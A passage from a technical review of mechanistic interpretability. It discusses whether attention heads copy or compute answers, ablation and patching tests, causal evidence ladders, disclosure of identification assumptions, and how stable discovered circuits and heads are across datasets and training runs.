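| Earlier numbers right, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

Wrong intermediate steps hardly mattered as long as the right answer was still there to copy. When a wrong number replaced it, the Qwen and Llama models gave that number more than 90% of the time. They were right more often with no final number than with a wrong one, so they could finish some of the calculations but copied the final number when there was one. The table's rows use slightly different sets of problems, but those differences are far too small to explain the gaps.

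The copying depends partly on how the text presents the number. Qwen copied a wrong last number 89% of the time when the text presented it as the answer, but only 45% when it stood alone. Copying also weakened in larger models, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied a wrong last number in only 9.5% of cases.

The evidence about individual heads is weaker than this behavioural evidence, as Liu acknowledges. In the Llama model, zeroing the five heads that attended most to the answer lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, whereas zeroing random sets of heads had no effect on average. In the Qwen model, zeroing the equivalent five heads made no difference. In Gemma, zeroing a single head lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, but replacing its output with its mean lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. That head wasn't among the five that attended most to the answer.

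Liu also looked for heads that might track the order of the reasoning steps. Sensitivity to order seemed to be concentrated in certain heads (p < 0.001). But random heads from the same layers gave similar results (p = 0.38), because removing almost any heads hurts a model that is already working from shuffled reasoning. This null result is evidence against special heads for step order. It is not evidence about whether the models copy numbers, which the experiments with altered reasoning test directly.

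### A test for exceeding copying

These studies suggest a test for a single head, although none of them carries out all of it.

1. State which answer the head should promote and why copying the attended token wouldn't promote it. Choose held-out prompts that don't contain this answer.
2. Split the head's contribution into $c_{\text{copy}}$ and a remainder, using its real attention weights.
3. Replace the remainder with its average over the reference prompts, let the later layers respond, and measure how far the predicted answer falls relative to other answers of the same kind. Do the same for $c_{\text{copy}}$.
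4. Repeat the measurements on heads from the same layer with similar copy scores.

The remainder is the part of a head's output that copying doesn't explain. The evidence shows that the head does more than copy if removing the remainder lowers the model's score for the predicted answer specifically, and the drop is clearly larger than for the comparison heads. A large remainder isn't enough by itself, since it may have nothing to do with the answer.

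The test can still overstate how much a head computes. The residual stream at a source position holds more than that position's own token, so a head that attends to "cloud" and promotes some third word may be relaying information that an earlier head or MLP layer wrote there, rather than computing the word itself. A previous-token head also copies a token's identity, but in a form that later heads can use rather than along that token's unembedding column, so the formula counts this copying as part of the remainder. Patching what the earlier component writes at the source position would help show where the information came from.

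The split can also understate what a head does, because it keeps the attention weights fixed and so doesn't measure how the head selects tokens. A head that always finds the right token among many plausible ones and then copies it would fail the test, even if finding the token was most of the difficulty. Testing a claim about how the head selects tokens requires changing its query or keys and checking whether its attention shifts as predicted.

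## Does showing that a head matters show what it computes?

Ablation can show that a model needs a head without showing what the head does. Huang ranks causal claims on a ladder of five rungs: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Information is decodable if a probe, a simple classifier trained on a head's activations, can read it from them. Huang claims only an intervention effect for the five heads in GPT-2 small, because the evidence that they are specific to copying did not hold up. Huang would want further evidence, such as activation patching or tests of how a head's output depends on its input, before claiming a mechanistic role.

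In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke separates four properties. A head is necessary if removing it damages a behaviour, and decodable if a probe can read task information from its activation. The damage is reversible if restoring the head's own activation repairs it. The head's state is transferable if moving it from one prompt into another makes the model perform the first prompt's computation in the second. Quirke draws these as a ladder, but argues that passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the next.

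Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, in which evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. In the running example, an associational question is whether a head's activation predicts that the model will say "cloud". An interventional question is whether changing the activation changes the logit of "cloud", on average over many prompts. A counterfactual question is whether, on one prompt where the model said "cloud", it would have said something else if the activation had been different.

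The three schemes line up roughly as follows. A dash means that the scheme has no separate place for the finding.

| Finding about a head | Huang | Quirke | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the task from its activation | Decodability | Decodability | Association |
| Removing it lowers the average score | Intervention effect | Necessity | Intervention |
| Removing it damages one task more than others | Specific contribution | Necessity | Intervention |
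| Restoring its activation repairs the damage | — | Reversal | Intervention |
| Its activation carries an operation into another prompt | — | Transfer | Intervention |
| One prompt's answer would have differed without it | — | — | Counterfactual |
| It performs a named computation | Mechanistic role | — | Counterfactual |

The schemes disagree most about necessity. Quirke tests it by removing heads and averaging the damage over prompts. Joshi and colleagues put it at the counterfactual level, because a head is necessary for an answer only if the model would have answered that very prompt $x_0$ differently without it:

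$$y_{z_h \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0) .$$

An average loss doesn't show how many prompts depend on the head. A mean loss of 0.5 nats could come from a loss of 5 nats on a tenth of the prompts and no loss on the rest, in which case the head is irrelevant to most of the answers.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single head, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the head. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that one can compute a component's effect exactly for a fixed prompt and a fixed replacement. The researcher still has to choose the replacement and decide whether to let later layers respond to it, and either choice can change the conclusion about the head. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point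 when they ask for a model that specifies what the experiment holds fixed.

### Why a higher rung need not include the lower ones

In Pearl's hierarchy, complete knowledge at a higher level answers the questions at the levels below it. Someone who knew what the model would do on every prompt under every intervention could work out all the correlations. But a higher-level finding about one head doesn't establish the lower-level findings, because each comes from a separate experiment that can fail for its own reasons.

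A head can have a large effect even if a probe can read almost nothing from it. The head in Llama 3.1-8B that attends overwhelmingly to the opening marker should have nearly the same activation on every prompt, but zeroing it reduced the model's programming score to zero.

A head can also perform a named computation but show no effect under ablation, if self-repair makes up for its loss. And it can perform that computation in more than one task. Removing an induction head that helps with word lists, program code and sums would damage performance on all three, and the head would fail Huang's fourth rung because its mechanism is general.

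A patch can also transfer an answer through components the model doesn't need. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, a patch produced the donor's answer through two units that play no part in the network's normal output. Listing the tests a head has passed is therefore more informative than naming only the strongest one.

### Quirke's transfer experiments

Quirke tested heads in three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts came from five families of short questions: arithmetic, number comparisons, number properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Each family had 25 items and included opposed operations, such as addition and subtraction. A family of factual questions served as a control.

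To find candidates, Quirke zeroed each head at every position and scored its selectivity as

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h) ,$$

where $\Delta_f(h)$ is the log-probability that the right answer loses in family $f$. Subtracting the largest loss in any other family makes this stricter than Huang's comparison with addition alone. The five highest-scoring heads formed the candidate set for that model and family. Counting the factual control, there were 18 such combinations, and 13 had a cleanly selective set.

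Probes then identified the question's family from each set's activations with 76% to 93% accuracy. Probes on random heads from the same layers did as well or better, so this is little evidence of anything specific to the selected heads.

For the reversal test, Quirke zeroed a head everywhere and restored its normal activation only at the prompt's positions or only at the answer's. Restoring it at every position would undo the ablation and repair all the damage whatever the head did, so the useful evidence is which positions produce the repair. Restoring Qwen's leading arithmetic head at the answer gave 100% repair, compared with 2% at the prompt, so the head seems to support the answer as the model produces it. Restoring a comparison head in Llama gave 104% repair at the prompt and −2% at the answer. A head that passes later layers information about which operation to perform should show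 the same pattern as the Llama head.

The transfer test moves a head's activation from a donor prompt that asks for one operation into a target prompt that asks for another. Suppose the target prompt is "What time is it 2 hours before 3:00?", whose answer is 1:00. These invented donor prompts illustrate the comparison and its three controls.

| Donor | Example | Expected result if the head carries the operation |
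|---|---|---|
| Different operation | 2 hours after 3:00 (5:00) | 5:00 gains |
| Same prompt | 2 hours before 3:00 (1:00) | Nothing changes |
| Same computation | 4 hours before 9:00 (5:00) | 5:00 gains much less |
| Same answer | 2 hours after 11:00 (1:00) | 5:00 gains, although the donor's answer is 1:00 |

The same-prompt donor is the usual self-patching check on the code. If the same-computation donor has as large an effect as the donor with a different operation, the patch is probably moving the donor's context in general. A similar effect from the same-answer donor suggests that the patch is moving something tied to the answer. Quirke also used random changes of matched size, and counted a transfer as successful only if it had a larger effect than the controls and changed which answer the model ranked first.

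About eight of the 15 combinations of model and family received the full set of controls, and these cover all three models and all five families. Quirke's summary lists eight heads or sets of heads, from five of the combinations, that matter mainly while the model reads the prompt. All eight heads or sets failed the transfer test, though in different ways. Patching a digit head in Llama or a date head in Mistral changed the donor answer's log-probability by only 0.001 nats, while patching a comparison head in Llama lowered it by 0.21 nats.

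On comparison questions, patching the five selected heads in Mistral lowered the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first from 73.0% to 64.5%. Patching from a same-answer donor lowered it even more, from 72.5% to 60.0%, so the patch disturbed the model without specifically transferring the operation.

Some of these failures are not very surprising, because if a probe can't read the operation from a head, there is no strong reason to expect the head to carry it into another prompt. Quirke counts all eight heads as decodable, but for some of them this can only mean that a probe can identify the family of the question. A probe on Mistral's leading date head identified the operation 56% of the time, with only two operations (before and after) to choose from. On Mistral's leading comparison head, it was right 4% of the time, with five to choose from. Of the heads mentioned, the operation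 was most readable from a digit head in Llama, at 92% accuracy, but that head matters mainly at the answer, and Quirke reports no transfer result for it alone.

### The time-arithmetic case

Qwen's time questions seemed especially promising. Removing the five selected heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on these questions, and by at most 0.486 nats on any other family of questions. The leading head is head 0 in the first layer. Restoring its activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%.

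Quirke then moved this head's activation from prompts that add time (the donors) into prompts that subtract it. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which makes that answer more than three times as likely. This rise does not show that the patch transferred addition, because donors that also subtract time raised the log-probability of their answer by 1.338 nats. When all five heads were patched, the increases were 1.328 nats with addition donors and 1.600 nats with subtraction donors.

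The difference of 0.129 nats between the two donors doesn't mean much by itself, because Quirke reports no confidence intervals for these patches and the two donors may differ from the target in different respects. If the addition donor uses the same times as the target, it can introduce only the change of operation. A same-computation donor with other times introduces those times, which could explain its larger effect. That effect would then be a poor measure of how much of the 1.209 nats to discount.

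The stronger evidence is that other answers also rose, including impossible ones and ones that merely had the right format. A head that switched the operation from subtraction to addition should favour the sum over these answers.

The head's layer also limits what it could have computed. A first-layer head reads only the tokens and their positions, so at most it could pass on the word "after" for later layers to interpret. Even a successful transfer would have shown only that the head relays an instruction, not that it does arithmetic.

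### What the positive controls establish

Quirke also tried the method on states that should be movable, because a failed transfer is weak evidence if the method can't detect a successful one. One was a function vector, an average task direction computed from prompts with examples. In Qwen, adding this vector to prompts that didn't specify which comparison to make raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite comparison.

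The failed tests were all of this harder kind, in which the patch has to override an instruction in the prompt. Several successes from earlier sections were of the easier kind, in which little or nothing in the prompt contradicts the patch. Wessel's test of the ABA and ABB heads used target prompts with no examples, and Yin and Steinhardt's study used target prompts with scrambled examples.

To test overriding, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer with four heads to add and subtract modulo 10, keeping only the last digit. Three training runs from different random starting points all learned the task perfectly. In one run, the residual stream at the position of the operation cue held a compact signal for the operation. Adding the average difference between the two operations to the residual stream there raised the rate of successful overrides from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best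 random vector of the same length. The other two runs formed no strong signal of this kind, so the method couldn't be tested on them.

These results show that the method can work, but neither positive control involved moving one head's activation against an explicit instruction in a large model. The function vector and the toy model's signal were both in the residual stream. The method may therefore be unable to detect the kind of state that a head in Qwen or Mistral would carry, so Quirke does not treat the failures as proof that no such state exists.

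A further experiment gives a more precise negative result, for a direction in the residual stream. Quirke gave Qwen problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$ and found a direction that separated the two inner operations well. Adding it while the model answered produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts in each direction. With no successes in 32 attempts, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is

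$$1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109 ,$$

well below the 30% that Quirke had chosen in advance as the effect to look for. The result was the same for $(a \pm b) + c$. This rules out a large effect for that direction at that layer, though in the multiplication problems one of the two directional tests barely disturbed the output and so provides weaker evidence.

The Mary-and-John task might be a better positive control. The prompt in that task determines the right name, yet Makelov and colleagues reversed the model's average preference by patching the residual stream after layer 8. Narrowing that patch to the heads that write the name-order signal would show whether the method can detect an override at the level of heads.

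### Can a head compute something that can't be moved?

A head's activation holds the result of a computation, but the rule that produced it is in the weights. Suppose a head adds numbers. On "3 + 4", it writes a vector that raises the logit of "7". If a researcher moves that activation into "8 − 2", the logit of "7" should rise again. A head that carried the instruction to add would instead raise the logit of "10". The adding head would therefore fail the test for transfer of the operation, even though it computes addition.

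The same holds for copying. Moving an induction head's activation from the w5 prompt should make the model say w5, but it can't make the model use induction on a prompt where it otherwise wouldn't. Quirke's transfer test is therefore a good way to check whether a head carries a reusable instruction about which operation to perform, but a poor way to check whether the head performs that operation. Quirke draws the conclusion only for such instructions.

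To test whether the head adds, a researcher could change one of its inputs. In "3 + 4", they could replace the value vectors the head reads at "4" with those from a prompt that has "5" in that position. A head that adds should now make "8" more likely, while one that only copies the number should make "5" more likely. Repeating this for many pairs of numbers, including pairs not used to find the head, would test the rule directly. Huang asks for this kind of input-dependence test.

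A real instruction might also fail to transfer because several heads share it. Suppose nine heads each push the model by +1 towards addition or −1 towards subtraction, and the sign of the total decides the operation. In a subtraction prompt the total is −9. Replacing one head's activation with its activation from an addition prompt changes the total to −7, so the model still subtracts even though that head carries a ninth of the instruction. Replacing five heads' activations changes the total to +1, and the model adds. Quirke's patches of five heads at once partly address this possibility, but with eleven such heads the total would still be −1. Choosing the five heads by ablation may also miss heads whose loss the model compensates for.

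Alternatively, a head may express the same information differently in different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which a name mover kept its role across sentence templates but carried entirely different signals. That could explain failures when the donor and target have different wording. It explains Quirke's results less well, because those prompts shared a template. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that internal states for copying were interchangeable between prompts of common words and prompts of rarer ones, so activations can transfer between prompts that need the same computation.

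As the opposite view holds, a failed transfer doesn't refute a claim about what a head computes, but it doesn't support one either. Someone who claims that a head computes something that can't be transferred needs another prediction that could fail, such as the change from "7" to "8" above.

### Stating what the inference assumes

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that papers often report what changed under an intervention without explaining why the change supports the proposed mechanism. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that inference is valid. Economists routinely state these assumptions when they estimate causal effects from data, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

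Conclusions from activation patching can depend on three assumptions: the chosen components account for all the causal routes, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the score reflects the property in question. Suppose that patching a head raises the model's score for "window" above its score for "cloud". A researcher who concludes that the head normally carries "window" relies on the second and third assumptions. If the patch changed only one direction in the head's activation, comparing it with a patch that replaces the whole activation tests the second. Checking the scores of unrelated words tests the third. The first matters only if the researcher claims that no other component carries the word.

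Lin and Liu want papers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and include a numbered list of assumptions in the main text. They also want papers to give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for each core assumption, and to explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

To show that this is not current practice, they audited ten papers, including the Mary-and-John study by Wang and colleagues.

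| Question | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Has a section on identification assumptions? | None; 6 discuss assumptions partially, 4 don't state them |
| Tries to falsify an assumption? | None; 3 include a partial sensitivity analysis |
| Uses a validation score in place of an assumption? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

One person coded these papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. By the stricter count, only two of the seven papers on activation patching did so.

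The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can't show whether the body of a paper contains a section on assumptions. They also agreed poorly on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu see this as a sign that current papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could equally mean that reviewers would struggle to apply the proposed rule, although a numbered list should be easier to recognise than scattered remarks.

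Part of the criticism of Wang and colleagues is unfair. Their study is faulted for never engaging with the concern about parallel routes that Makelov and colleagues raised, but that work came out a year later. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which are direct evidence that an intervention can activate another route.

Lin and Liu consider three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and they reply that their rule covers only papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that it doesn't commit anyone to a particular causal framework. They take more seriously the third, that the lists could become boilerplate. They propose that reviewers distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but this relies heavily on the judgement that their own coders found difficult.

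Joshi and colleagues did a similar count of 186 claims from 50 papers. In about half, the wording could imply a stronger claim than the method supports, for example when a paper reports a patching result by saying that a head "encodes" something. Their classification depends on a fixed reading of such verbs, which authors may have used loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

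Nanda and colleagues take a pragmatic view and would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative about new cases only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task and fail elsewhere. This seems right for claims about mechanism, but a researcher who only wants to steer a model on prompts like those already tested doesn't need to rule out such explanations.

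### How far the findings vary

A claim about a head also depends on the prompts, search method and trained model used to reach it. Méloux and colleagues measured how much findings vary with the first two. They studied circuits, sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour, and scored the connections (edges) rather than whole heads. When they computed each edge's exact effect on each prompt in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they used a fast gradient-based approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

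This much variation doesn't by itself make the average unreliable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}} = 5\%$$

of the mean. Huang's two halves of 100 prompts ranked the heads almost identically, as this would suggest. The variation matters more for claims about individual prompts, where the same edge may have a large effect on one and hardly any on another.

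Building a circuit adds another source of instability, because the procedure has to keep or discard each edge, and a small change in an average can move an edge across the threshold. Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing examples with replacement from the original one, then built a circuit from each using the approximate scores. They measured the overlap between two sets of edges as

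$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|} .$$

The average overlap across all models and tasks was 0.561, which corresponds to about 14 shared edges between two circuits of 20 edges each. Newly generated datasets gave a higher overlap of 0.790. New datasets should also introduce sampling variation, so some of the instability may come from the repeated examples in the resampled datasets.

The choice of method could matter even more. On the Mary-and-John task in an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters, one method's circuit had an overlap of 0.071 with the reference circuit. But the circuits for that task had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they explained the model poorly and it's not surprising that they differed from each other.

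Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They caution that instability doesn't prove that many explanations fit the model equally well, since noise or approximation error could also cause it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different circuits can represent the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task much like the running example, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Although the circuits differed between bands, edges found with one band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

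Their test could detect real differences. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The test found differences in both structure and function. For the copying task, the test could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. A head that appears in one extracted circuit but not in another therefore has not necessarily changed its role.

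They also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only those in the circuit, could raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can thus pass a test that keeps whole heads even when the researcher has misidentified which of the heads' connections matter.

The selection of heads can be more stable under one arrangement of the evidence than under another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selected heads separately for several arrangements, with up to five random seeds for each. In the three fixed arrangements, every seed gave the same heads. In the random arrangement, the overlap between pairs of the three listed sets ranged from 5/9 to 6/7. Changing the arrangement made a larger difference than changing the seed. Head 2 in layer 10 was the only head selected for the "front" arrangement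 but was not among the twelve selected for "back", so a claim that this head matters needs to specify the arrangement.

Retraining a model can change its heads too. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many copies of small GPT-style models from different random starting points. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable. AdamW, a training method that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads more consistent between copies.

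This measure covers attention but not what the heads write. It does show that a head's number has no meaning outside its own trained model. To test whether a result holds in another trained copy, a researcher has to search for the head again by its behaviour and repeat the intervention.
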